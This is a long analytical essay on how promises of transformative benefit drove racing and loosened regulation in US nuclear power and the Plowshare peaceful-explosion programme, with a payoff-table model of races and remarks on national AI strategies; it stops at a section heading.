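# How promises of transformative benefit have driven racing in past dual-use technologies, and what this implies for AI

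## How a promise of benefit can speed up a race

Since the 1950s, governments, companies and scientists have promoted nuclear energy, genetic engineering, advanced computing, nanotechnology and now artificial intelligence (AI) with claims of enormous civilian benefit. Each of these technologies could also do great harm. The claims may have made people hurry, take chances and put off writing rules, but fear of a military rival, the hope of profit and the desire for national prestige were often present too, and any of them can produce the same haste.

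Benefits also differ in who gets to keep them. Suppose a new kind of reactor halves the price of electricity. Households gain whichever country builds it first, and a country that comes second still gets cheap power a few years later. But only one firm or country can hold a monopoly on selling the reactor, and everyone else pays. The people who set the programme's schedule may be thinking about that monopoly, even though the minister who announces it will talk about cheap power.

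A dual-use technology has large civilian uses and can also serve weapons or cause mass harm. A promise here is a public claim that a technology will bring very large civilian benefits that nobody has yet produced. It need not be a pledge from one party to another, a difference Nerlich (2017) noticed between the scholarly and everyday uses of the word. A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it expects a rival to get there first. Two laboratories that hurry for other reasons are not racing. Risk tolerance is how much danger decision-makers accept to get a result, or to get it sooner. Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could have pursued, so a project that stalls because the machine does not work is not an example of it.

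### Four routes from promise to haste

A promise of benefit speeds up a race most plainly by attracting money. Most new technologies need years of spending before they earn anything, so their promoters have to persuade funders. Joly writes in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise needs an urgent problem for the technology to solve and some reason to believe the person making the claim. Promoters also have to displace competing technologies. Joly recalls that molecular biologists who championed genetically modified crops presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left.

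Researchers move to fields that attract funding. In *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, Borup and Konrad (2004) describe how "nanotechnology" became an umbrella term for work that physicists, chemists and biochemists were already doing, although some of them found the label confining. Funding does not necessarily stop when a technology disappoints. Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that promoters blame the failure on too little money or too much legislation, which turns it into an argument for more funding and fewer rules.

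A promise of benefit can also make slowing a technology seem harmful, because its benefits would arrive later. Joly quotes a senior official of the US Commerce Department who told a conference in December 2004 that, given what nanotechnology might do for the hungry, the blind and the sick, "it would be unethical, in my view, to attempt to halt" its progress. If a treatment is going to work, people do suffer while they wait for it. But the official offered only two options, the earliest opportunity or a halt, and left out more limited restraints such as six months of extra tests or a licence for the riskiest experiments. Nobody can weigh those restraints from a list of hopes, without knowing how likely the benefit is and how long the delay would last. The argument has since spread to AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc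 Andreessen, who treats technology as the remedy for every material problem and regulation as an obstacle to it.

A civilian promise gives a programme with military or commercial aims a purpose that is awkward to oppose. During the French debate on genetically modified crops, activists opposed a maize that produced a digestive enzyme for patients with cystic fibrosis, and supporters accused them of keeping treatment from sick children. The promise of treatment made questions about the maize's pollen sound like indifference to those children. Joly writes that it later emerged that there were alternatives to using a modified plant and that the risk of contamination by pollen deserved serious attention. This does not mean the promise was insincere.

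Joly also observes that promoters describe a technology as radically new when they speak to investors, policymakers and patent offices, but as a small step beyond what farmers or chemists have always done when people worry about safety. An audience that hears only the second description has little reason to write new rules. Where a government agency has itself become an advocate of the promise, the body that would write the rules also wants the programme to succeed.

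In the remaining route, a forecast becomes a target. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast the number of components on a computer chip was growing. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls it by far the most successful example of keeping technical progress in line with past promises, since circuit densities doubled every 18 to 24 months for almost 40 years, though no law of nature required it. According to Joly, calling the pattern a "law" suggested it was inescapable, and with enough money and effort the prediction nearly fulfilled itself. A chip maker that believes the forecast has to plan for rivals who believe it too, and a firm that keeps to its own best pace then looks late. This route leads most directly to a race in the strict sense, because each side can use the forecast to estimate when the other will reach the target.

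### The promise-requirement cycle

These routes explain how a promise gets a programme started. The sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about the future change what people do in the present, addresses why the programme then becomes hard to slow. An early work in the field, *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), followed a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Its central claim is that people convert promises into requirements at the level of the single project, the technical field and the wider culture.

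Borup and Konrad describe the conversion as a "promise-requirement cycle". It starts with a vague picture of a possible world, which enough people accept as worth exploring. Funders and engineers then set an agenda by working out which specific functions the technology would need, and a project gets money and a "protected space", a period in which it can develop without having to cover its own costs. The agenda creates obligations. Researchers who took the money have to deliver, and officials who announced the goal have to keep supporting it or explain why they stopped. As results come in, the parties revise the promise and the cycle repeats. The gap between promise and reality may narrow with each round, though Borup and Konrad add that it does not always.

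French hybrid maize shows the steps by which a promise came to be treated as a national necessity within several years. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, recount how French experts toured the United States after the Second World War looking for farming methods to copy. They picked out hybrid maize, and field trials followed. The government's Monnet Plan aimed to increase the land under maize from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares between 1948 and 1952, and the yield from 1.5 to 2 tonnes per hectare. By December 1952, a professor of plant genetics was telling a maize conference that the country needed to organise the production of hybrid seed. The growers' association set up a national system to do so, and the state's agricultural research institute bred varieties suited to French soils and weather.

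According to a founding article of the field, quoted by Nerlich, expectations build "mutually binding obligations and agendas" among researchers, investors and regulators. These obligations can fail, however. Borup and Konrad also describe "hype-disappointment cycles", in which expectations grow, collapse more or less suddenly and stop coordinating people, though they sometimes revive later in another form. In Joly's account, bigger promises also provoke stronger reactions, so a very large promise can backfire on those who make it by creating opposition that slows the technology down.

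The cycle explains why a programme is hard to stop once people have staked budgets and reputations on it, but this is only limited evidence about haste. A programme can persist for decades while moving slowly. To move fast, it also needs something like a deadline, or a rival whose own agenda looks like proof that the promise is real. Van Lente's thesis rests on three case studies and Joly and Le Renard's article on four, all chosen because somebody had made a promise. A causal claim would require comparing them with technologies that moved just as fast without one. *Sociology of low expectations*, by Gardner, Samuel and Williams, comes closest to providing that comparison. It studied a clinical team that offered deep brain stimulation to children with movement disorders, and found that modest and uncertain visions can also give a project momentum.

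### Lock-in and the national AI strategies

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) extend the idea from engineers to governments. They read the AI strategy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all issued between 2016 and 2020, and found much the same story in each: AI is inevitable, the nation's prosperity and security depend on it, the outcome is uncertain, and so leaders must act. They remark that these claims fit together badly, because if AI is unstoppable, it is hard to see what leaders could steer. The countries hoped to use AI for quite different purposes, from medicine and clean transport in France to "social governance" in China.

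They argue that lock-in follows once governments attach money, principles and regulation to the vision, because these turn into projects, infrastructure and organisations that make the country's path hard to leave. Politicians who have put their reputations at risk also come under pressure to produce the success they announced. Joly adds an economic mechanism, in which technologies improve with use because users learn, costs fall with scale and complementary products appear, while alternatives that nobody supported early on stop being real options.

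Bareis and Katzenbach make the claim cautiously. They write that the path "might even lead to lock-in effects", and they expect resistance, patent litigation and changes of government to interfere. The caution is warranted because their evidence consists of texts. A close reading can show that four governments described AI as inevitable, but not that this description led to any spending that rivalry would not have produced anyway. The same documents repeatedly invoke rivalry. Germany's high-tech strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow", and the US Department of Defense wrote that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with systems irrelevant to the defence of its people. When a budget rises after documents like these, the promise, the threat or both could have caused the increase.

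### How the division of the prize changes the choice

A promise of benefit could also slow a race if the benefit can be shared. For example, France could share early detection of disease, one of the goals in its AI strategy, with Germany and lose nothing. If each side gains from a success wherever it happens, neither has much reason to fear coming second, and both have a reason to exchange safety data, divide up the work or agree on a slower pace. The AI strategies seem to have contained few visions of this kind. Katzenbach complained of their absence in *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI as a public good* (2019), an interview on the website of HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute.

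An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on how the benefit is divided. Two developers, A and B, each choose a careful programme or a rushed one. The technology is worth 100 in total. If both are careful, there is no accident and each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one rushes, it is certain to finish first, but there is a 20% chance of an accident that destroys the whole benefit for both. If both rush, each again has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk of an accident rises to 40%. The table gives A's average payoff, then B's.

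| Choices | Winner keeps everything | Both share equally |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A rushes, B careful | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |
| A careful, B rushes | 0, 80 | 40, 40 |
| Both rush | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

When the winner keeps everything, A does better by rushing whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 80 by rushing and 50 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 30 by rushing and 0 by being careful. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 30, when they could each have had 50 by being careful. When they share the benefit equally, A does better by being careful whatever B does, getting 50 rather than 40 if B is careful and 40 rather than 30 if B rushes.

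Making the prize ten times larger multiplies every number in the table by ten, so no one's choice changes. More generally, let *V* be the total benefit and *w* the fraction that goes to the winner. Against a careful rival, rushing brings 0.8*wV* and care brings 0.5*V*, so rushing is better only if *w* is above 0.625. Against a rival who rushes, rushing brings 0.3*V* and care brings 0.8(1 − *w*)*V*, which gives the same threshold. *V* cancels out of both comparisons, so the choice depends on the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first to succeed is than those who come second.

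The size of the prize does matter if an accident causes damage of its own. If each side also loses 200 in an accident, both developers now prefer care when the winner takes all of a prize of 100. If the prize rises to 1,000, both rush again, whereas under equal sharing the larger prize only strengthens the case for care. An inflated promise is therefore most dangerous where the winner keeps most of the benefit, because it makes developers there more willing to take risks.

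The table leaves out time, which can undo the good result. If care on both sides delays the technology so long that it loses more than a fifth of its value, one developer does better by rushing, even with equal shares. This is a numerical example of the cost-of-delay argument, which would apply even to a developer with no rival. Sharing can also lead to too little effort. Joly, who favours innovation by open collaboration, concedes that many users of open-source software wait for somebody else to write it. Published mathematical models of AI races treat such trade-offs in far more detail.

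Who keeps which benefits depends on patents, export controls, supply contracts and military secrecy, not on speeches about benefiting all humanity. Developers will respond to the division they expect, so a promise of shared benefit gives rivals a reason to cooperate only if they believe the benefits will be shared.

### A test for the cases

Since a promise and a race so often appear together, each historical case has to answer four questions:

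1. What did promoters promise, and on what basis?
2. What sped up?
3. Which danger did decision-makers accept, or which rule did they drop or leave unwritten?
4. Which rival explanation fits the same facts?

The basis of a promise matters because of a conflict that Joly and Le Renard describe. Promoters must present a technology as radically new to justify a great effort, but people judge whether a claim is credible by past experience, which is scarce for a radically new technology. Hybrid maize had American harvests and French field trials behind it. Much of what the American official said about nanotechnology in 2004 concerned things that nobody had yet done. If a promise with so little evidence behind it loosened budgets and rules, more of that effect came from the promise itself.

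Evidence that a race sped up has to be something that can be dated or counted, such as an earlier deadline, a larger budget or a skipped stage of testing. Ambitious language alone is not enough. Showing greater risk tolerance also requires some sign that the people in charge knew of the danger, since they may otherwise have been ignorant of it.

A rival explanation for the haste is any cause other than the promise, such as military fear, profit or prestige. Timing helps to distinguish such causes from the promise. If a programme was already racing before anyone made the promise, or kept its pace after the promise had collapsed, something else was driving it. It also helps to look at who made the decision and what they wanted. Sometimes the two causes will have worked together, as when generals wanted a programme for their own reasons and the promise of cheap electricity persuaded legislators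 to approve it. In that case the promise still sped up the programme, even if the generals didn't care about electricity prices.

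## Nuclear power stations, 1953 to 1979: cheap electricity and the contest to build first

Nuclear power stations split heavy atoms, usually uranium, in a process called fission, and use the heat to raise steam for a turbine. Fission also powers atomic bombs, and for eight years after Hiroshima the United States used it for little else. Promises of other benefits were common in those years. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, recall that the physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee in December 1945 that atomic power "can cure as well as kill". Newsweek anticipated tiny atomic generators wired into clothing to keep the wearer warm in winter.

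This promise alone did not produce a civilian power station. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in their official history *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, write that the United States devoted virtually all its atomic resources to weapons and defence between 1946 and 1952. Uranium was scarce, and a 1946 law had made the technology a government monopoly.

### Two speeches and a sceptical industry

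In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that "peaceful power from atomic energy is no dream of the future". He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and supplying electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world". He said the capability was already proved, which was true in a narrow sense. An experimental reactor in Idaho had generated a little electricity in December 1951, and the Navy had been running a prototype submarine reactor since March 1953, but nobody had shown that a reactor could produce electricity at an acceptable price.

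The Soviet Union did not agree to the shared stock of uranium, and the stock was never created. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* reports that Eisenhower kept Atoms for Peace anyway, as "a banner for nuclear commerce". The plan for sharing the benefit became largely a programme for selling and lending American reactors abroad.

The more famous promise came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran both the weapons programme and reactor research. In 1954 he told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also forecast an end to great famines and much longer lifespans.

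Strauss very probably meant fission, although defenders of the nuclear industry have long argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The Commission had a secret fusion programme at the time, which Strauss championed and could not have mentioned in public. But the historian Thomas Wellock, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion reading. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned fission. A few days later, when radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

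Strauss's own engineers did not expect this. According to Holl and colleagues, none of the Commission's reactor projects at the time of Eisenhower's speech promised significant civilian power within the decade. Walker and Wellock write that reactors were certain to cost much more to build and run than plants burning coal or oil, and participants in a 1957 industry symposium saw little chance of profit for about ten years. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the slogan "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, which also covered the plant and the wires.

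Strauss told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and James Ramey, a later commissioner, recalled that nobody took the statement very seriously. His promise, the best known in the history of nuclear power, probably led to very little investment. More modest forecasts that gave dates and prices had more influence, as the reactor orders of the 1960s would show.

### The contest to build first

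Talk of a race began before either speech. In March 1953 the National Security Council adopted a policy making economically competitive nuclear power a goal of national importance. Later that year Thomas Murray, one of the Commission's five members, announced a full-scale power reactor and warned that "power-hungry countries will gravitate toward the U.S.S.R." if it won the nuclear power race. According to Time's report of the speech, Murray also feared that a slow civilian programme could deprive the weapons programme of uranium, because Belgium and South Africa supplied the ore for American bombs and wanted to learn how to build power plants in return.

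The reactor that Murray announced had begun as an engine for an aircraft carrier, a project the Pentagon had cancelled. The Commission gave it to Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval reactor staff because that was the quickest way to get a working plant. Some members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy questioned building it at full scale when it had no chance of producing power economically. Most of the doubts faded when a Pittsburgh utility offered a site at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and a share of the cost. Murray made his announcement before Eisenhower went to the United Nations, so Atoms for Peace cannot explain the decision to build Shippingport.

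The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States could soon each claim a first in nuclear power. In June 1954 the Soviet Union connected a reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, to the electricity grid. It produced about 5 megawatts, enough for a small town. In October 1956 Britain opened Calder Hall, the first nuclear station of industrial size. The station was mainly for making plutonium for British bombs, and the electricity was a by-product. Shippingport, the first full-scale nuclear plant in the United States, reached its full 60 megawatts in December 1957. It cost about $55 million, or more than $900 per kilowatt of capacity.

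The United States had the least need to hurry because its coal was cheap. Power cost more abroad, so reactors could compete there at an earlier stage of development. The Justice Department (1957) made this point when it described the "world-wide race" behind the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own reactors. Walker and Wellock attribute the act partly to a long-range need for energy but mostly to the wish to keep American leadership, raise the country's prestige and show that the atom had peaceful uses. This is strong evidence that rivalry was a cause, though the wish to show peaceful uses is hard to separate from the promise of benefit.

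The argument came to a head in 1956, when Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield introduced a bill that would have ordered the Commission to build six large nuclear plants, each with a different design and in a different part of the country. Gore said that losing the race to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic". He also spoke of a moral responsibility to develop a marvellous source of energy and thereby answer Soviet propaganda about American warmongering. In his speech, the case for nuclear power's benefits was almost the same as the case for racing, because the first country to deliver such a great benefit would win the respect of the others.

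Private companies had by then pledged an estimated $358 million towards reactors, according to Time's *Atomic Power*. Supporters of the bill thought this too slow, but Strauss disagreed. "We are not engaged in a kilowatt race," he said in June 1956, in a speech reported in The Press' *Development of Atom Power* (1956). He wanted experimental prototypes of every promising type first, and warned against tying up scarce engineers in plants of "present primitive designs". Strauss had promised electricity too cheap to meter, yet he was also the chief opponent of rushing to build plants. His reasons were partly political, since he preferred private industry and suspected the Democrats of wanting a publicly owned atomic power system.

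The bill passed the Senate and failed in the House by twelve votes. Senator Clinton Anderson, who supported it, blamed private power companies and coal interests for the defeat (reproduced in Atomic Insights, *Senator Clinton Anderson on fossil fuel opposition to atomic energy*). The pressure continued. At their convention that August, the Democrats called the Commission too slow and too cautious. Holl and colleagues point out that nobody in the 1956 campaign attacked the programme as reckless. By December, The Press (1956) reported, Strauss was recommending steps "without delay" towards five more reactors, while still disputing the claim that America lagged behind Britain.

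### The accident study and the liability cap

The Commission knew that a reactor might have a catastrophic accident. In March 1957 it published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study, known as WASH-740, that estimated the effects of accidents at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles from a city of a million people. In the worst case, half of the reactor's radioactive fission products would escape in bad weather, killing about 3,400 people and injuring 43,000. Property damage would reach $7 billion. In the mildest case, the containment building would hold and nobody outside the plant would die.

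The Brookhaven scientists had no operating record from which to calculate how likely the worst case was. The experts they consulted estimated the chance of a major release at anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. The highest estimate was ten thousand times the lowest, so the study could support almost any view of the risk. The study did show that the people in charge knew of the danger, so their next decisions were a case of risk tolerance.

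Reactor manufacturers would not go ahead without protection against the cost of such an accident, and private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant. Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act, which Eisenhower signed in September 1957. It required operators to buy as much insurance as private companies would sell, and the government would pay up to $500 million above that sum. The act capped liability to the public at the total, about $560 million, which was 8% of the damage in WASH-740's worst case. Losses beyond the cap would be compensated only if Congress voted more money. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* (2023) describes the bill as passing with little controversy or discussion.

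Expecting to pay for an accident can make rivals careful, as in the example of the two developers, and a liability cap removes most of that cost. The effect was weaker in 1957, because a utility would still have lost a very expensive plant, and without the Act the victims of a bankrupt utility might have received less than $560 million. But the Act did move part of the risk to taxpayers and people living downwind, which removed an obstacle that would have slowed construction.

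### A regulator that also promoted

The 1954 Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging nuclear power and protecting the public from it, on top of its weapons work. Commissioner Willard Libby expressed the agency's worry in 1955, when he said the great hazard was that this benefit to mankind would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". He was arguing that delay would deprive people of the benefit, and he helped to write the rules, so his remark is the most direct evidence in this case that the promise itself loosened regulation.

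Officials did not know how years of radiation would affect steel, or how hot uranium would react with water in an accident, and reactor designs differed too much for a single set of standards. They therefore licensed each plant in two steps. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk, but it had to settle the remaining safety questions before loading fuel. The chairman of the Commission's outside safety committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

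Walker and Wellock acknowledge that officials knew the wisdom of this was debatable but saw no alternative, given the state of the technology and "the commitment to the rapid development of atomic power". That commitment was a choice, since a government in less of a hurry could have required complete safety data first and accepted fewer plants. The two-step licence also made it harder to refuse a plant at the second stage, because by then the utility had spent most of its money.

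A proposed plant on Lake Erie strained the arrangement almost at once. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a design meant to make more fuel than it burns. The Commission granted a construction permit despite the safety committee's reservations. The Joint Committee, which had been demanding more speed, was furious at how the Commission had handled the decision. The reactor partially melted down in October 1966, without harming the public.

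In 1964 and 1965 Brookhaven revised its accident study to cover the larger reactors that companies were planning. The new worst-case estimate was about 45,000 deaths. The Commission did not publish the revision, and released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. Its duty to promote reactors gave it an added reason to withhold the estimate.

### Fixed prices and bigger reactors

For some years after 1957, the race slowed considerably. Cheap Middle Eastern oil and rising coal output undercut nuclear power in Europe, and President Kennedy chose a crash space programme while federal spending on demonstration reactors declined. The companies that sold reactors drove the next rush to build.

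On 12 December 1963, Jersey Central Power and Light Company announced that it would buy a 515-megawatt nuclear plant from General Electric for Oyster Creek, New Jersey. General Electric offered the whole plant for a fixed price, adjustable only for inflation. The industry called this a "turnkey" contract because the buyer had only to turn the key. Jersey Central expected the plant to be cheaper than a conventional one within five years of starting up. Utilities soon bought eight more plants on similar terms, without government subsidies, and then far more with no price guarantee. Within four years of the announcement, they had ordered 75 plants with a total capacity of more than 45,000 megawatts.

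General Electric and its main rival, Westinghouse, lost heavily on the fixed-price plants. They appear to have accepted the losses to win a market they expected to be enormous, as firms do when they believe the first seller will keep most of the customers. Each contract also looked like proof that the promise of cheap electricity had come true. Holl and colleagues write that the purchases strengthened the impression that "the era of commercial nuclear power was at hand". A utility manager in 1966 could see that competitors were buying reactors at attractive prices, but not what the reactors had cost to build.

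Reactors grew in size even faster than in number. By 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the largest plant with real operating experience produced 255. Bigger plants promised cheaper electricity, because the cost of a reactor does not double when its output does. But Holl and colleagues conclude that most of the new designs rested on "assumptions and extrapolations" about safety and reliability. Companies could have run a few 500-megawatt plants for several years before ordering anything twice as large, and this is the clearest example of a skipped stage in this case.

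The jump in reactor size changed the safety problem. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. In a small plant, engineers could expect the containment building to hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. By the mid-1960s they could no longer count on this for the largest plants. Safety came to depend on emergency core cooling, a system of pumps and tanks that floods the fuel with water after a break.

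In 1971, with dozens of large reactors already on order or under construction, the Commission learned from experiments that these systems might not work as designed. It issued interim standards at once. Critics challenged them during about a year and a half of public hearings in 1972 and 1973, and the Commission eventually tightened the rules somewhat. The hearings turned local quarrels into a national argument about reactor safety. Many people concluded that the Commission had a stake in nuclear power and had allowed reactors to be built before there was enough evidence that they were safe.

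Congress broke up the Commission in October 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research and development, duties that the 1954 Act had combined twenty years earlier. Congress was preoccupied with the oil crisis, and supporters of the breakup wanted a regulator whose independence would help nuclear power as well as restrain it.

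### Costs and cancellations

The supposedly cheap plants cost far more to build than expected. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), 75 American reactors on which construction began between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Those begun in 1966 and 1967 cost roughly twice their estimates, and overruns were generally larger for reactors begun later.

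Several causes contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. Cost estimates for large reactors came from extrapolation, so many were probably too low from the start. In 1971 a federal court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Commission had to consider environmental damage other than radiation, which added to a licensing backlog. Changes to safety rules made builders alter half-finished plants. Then the 1973 oil embargo added to inflation, and demand for electricity began to grow more slowly than utilities had assumed.

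Reactor orders had nearly stopped by the time President Carter took office in 1977. Holl and colleagues count about fifty reactor projects dropped by the early 1980s, and note that weak demand led utilities to cancel coal plants too. The stagnation was already under way when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The accident deepened it and led to stricter rules.

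### How far the promise explains the haste

Cold War prestige best explains why the United States hurried to develop nuclear power between 1953 and 1957. Officials said so openly. McKinney's *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy as an Instrument in International Relations* (1956) argued for atomic power abroad on the ground that military and ordinary economic aid were no longer enough to meet "the Soviet threat". The timing fits as well, since the promises of 1945 had produced no power programme and the fear of falling behind produced one within months. But that fear depended on the promise, because nobody would have worried about losing a race to build power stations they thought useless.

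The demand for weapons plutonium explains why Britain built Calder Hall, but it doesn't explain well why the United States built Shippingport. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. Bomb makers want the fuel taken out early, before unwanted forms of plutonium build up, while utilities want to leave it in as long as possible. Britain accepted a compromise between the two because it needed the plutonium. The United States already had separate reactors for making plutonium, and its civilian programme drew on the military mainly for engineers and designs from the Navy. Britain also wanted to build quickly because it was short of coal. In 1957, after the Suez crisis interrupted its oil supply, the government roughly tripled its nuclear building programme.

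Competition between vendors explains more of the race in the 1960s than either of these. There was no military need for an 1,100-megawatt reactor in New Jersey or Illinois, and neither Kennedy nor Johnson was pressing for one. The promise of cheap electricity still mattered, because General Electric would not have sold plants at a loss unless it expected a very large market.

The promise of nuclear power had its clearest effect on regulation. Fear of the Soviet Union can explain an early start at Shippingport, but Libby opposed strict regulation because he thought it might destroy a great benefit. The two-step licence and the liability cap also served to protect that benefit. Commissioners might have been just as lenient for prestige alone, though they gave other reasons too.

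### The case that caution cost lives

Many people who study energy draw a different lesson from this history. Coal smoke kills people during a power station's normal operation, whereas nuclear accidents are rare. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity Generation and Health*, estimated about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal in Europe, and fewer than 0.1 from nuclear power. On figures like these, a rule that prevents one reactor accident but leaves several coal plants running for another decade can easily do more harm than good. WASH-740 described what a reactor might do in the worst conditions, but did not count the deaths from the coal plant it would replace.

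Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, calculated that nuclear electricity prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Peter Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, estimated that additional reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015 if costs had kept falling and construction had kept growing as they did before the late 1960s. The complaint that American regulators are too slow has also had political effect. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, trace five decades of attempts to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, up to the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order from President Trump.

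The first part of this argument is very strong. Libby was right that delay could kill people, even if he could not have known how many, and the American public never suffered anything like the accident in WASH-740. Lang's larger figure is much less certain. It extends a trend from a period when manufacturers were selling plants below cost, and it assumes that buyers would have kept ordering reactors after growth in electricity demand slowed. Regulation was only one of the reasons they stopped. Some of the cost of regulation also came from the earlier rush to build, because utilities had ordered reactors three or four times larger than any with a substantial operating record, and the Commission was still working out how to cool them in an emergency during construction.

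## Peaceful nuclear explosions, 1957 to 1996: a civilian promise in the way of a test ban

A peaceful nuclear explosion is a nuclear bomb set off for a civilian purpose, such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas. When the nuclear powers began negotiating a test ban in 1958, they therefore had to decide whether to exempt civilian explosions. An exemption would let a country go on testing weapons and call the tests engineering, but a ban without one would give up whatever civilian benefits the explosions might have had. The Atomic Energy Commission, which already promoted and regulated power reactors, ran the American programme through its division of military application.

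### Harbours, canals and "clean" bombs

The Suez crisis of 1956 prompted the idea of digging canals with nuclear explosives. *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) traces the idea to Harold Brown, a physicist at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, who wondered whether they could cut a new sea-level canal. In 1957 an underground test called Rainier left a cavity much as physicists had predicted, and oil, gas and mining companies took an interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare the same year, naming it after Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares.

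Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, became the project's loudest advocate. "We will change the earth's surface to suit us," he wrote in a 1962 book with Allen Brown. In Alaska he told a newspaper that anyone whose mountain was in the wrong place should drop him a card. He and Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, had discussed clearing the smog from Los Angeles by blowing a hole in the surrounding mountains.

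Fallout was an obvious objection, and the promoters answered it with the "clean" bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion, and most of its long-lived fallout comes from fission. If designers could get nearly all the energy from fusion, the bomb would leave much less radioactive debris. In June 1957 Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, cofounders of the Livermore laboratory, spoke of weapons that were 96% "pure".

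The other 4% matters when the explosions are large. An early plan for an Alaskan harbour called for 2.4 megatons in all. If 4% of that came from fission, the fission alone would have released 96 kilotons, about six times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Fusion also releases neutrons that make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. Designers considered absorbing the neutrons with boron, but one of them said this would not solve the problem, because the neutrons would first have to be slowed with a material such as polyethylene, which would produce radioactive carbon.

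### The meeting of 24 June 1957

By 1957 fallout had become a political issue around the world. An American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 had given the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing. President Eisenhower was open to a ban, and in August 1956 he had told Strauss that the United States could accept one because its weapons were better than the Soviet Union's.

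Lawrence, Teller and a Livermore colleague, Mark Mills, went to the White House on 24 June 1957 to argue that testing should continue so that the laboratories could perfect the clean bomb. According to the notes for chapter nineteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the weapons physicists, Eisenhower suggested at the end of the meeting that the United States might share the clean bomb with "the other fellow". If the aim was to spare civilians from fallout, sharing it made sense, because Soviet fallout was as harmful as American fallout. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that sharing would not be a good idea.

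The visit plainly impressed Eisenhower, who told reporters two days later to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, which was more than the physicists had claimed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had also heard the physicists but remained sceptical, and wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban. A White House *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) quotes the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as calling it "a stupid thing to discuss clean atomic weapons".

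On 9 August Eisenhower approved Hardtack, the next big series of Pacific tests (*Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, 1957). The clean bomb may have made that decision easier. But Hardtack would also test missile warheads, which the armed forces wanted in any case, and clean designs were poorly suited to them. Herbert York, Livermore's director, had calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, far too much for the missiles then planned. In 1956 his laboratory had been working on a light missile warhead whose design greatly increased the fallout.

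Despite his enthusiasm, Eisenhower was soon pursuing a ban. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he turned to a new committee of science advisers, who told him that inspectors could verify a ban and that it would serve the country's interests. In the summer of 1958 he sent experts, including Lawrence, to Geneva to discuss verification with the Soviet side. Brotherhood of the Bomb quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who was surprised by how willing Lawrence was to accept a ban. Test-ban talks opened on 31 October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their tests. The June meeting delayed those talks by about a year at most, if at all.

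### The moratorium and the first Plowshare tests

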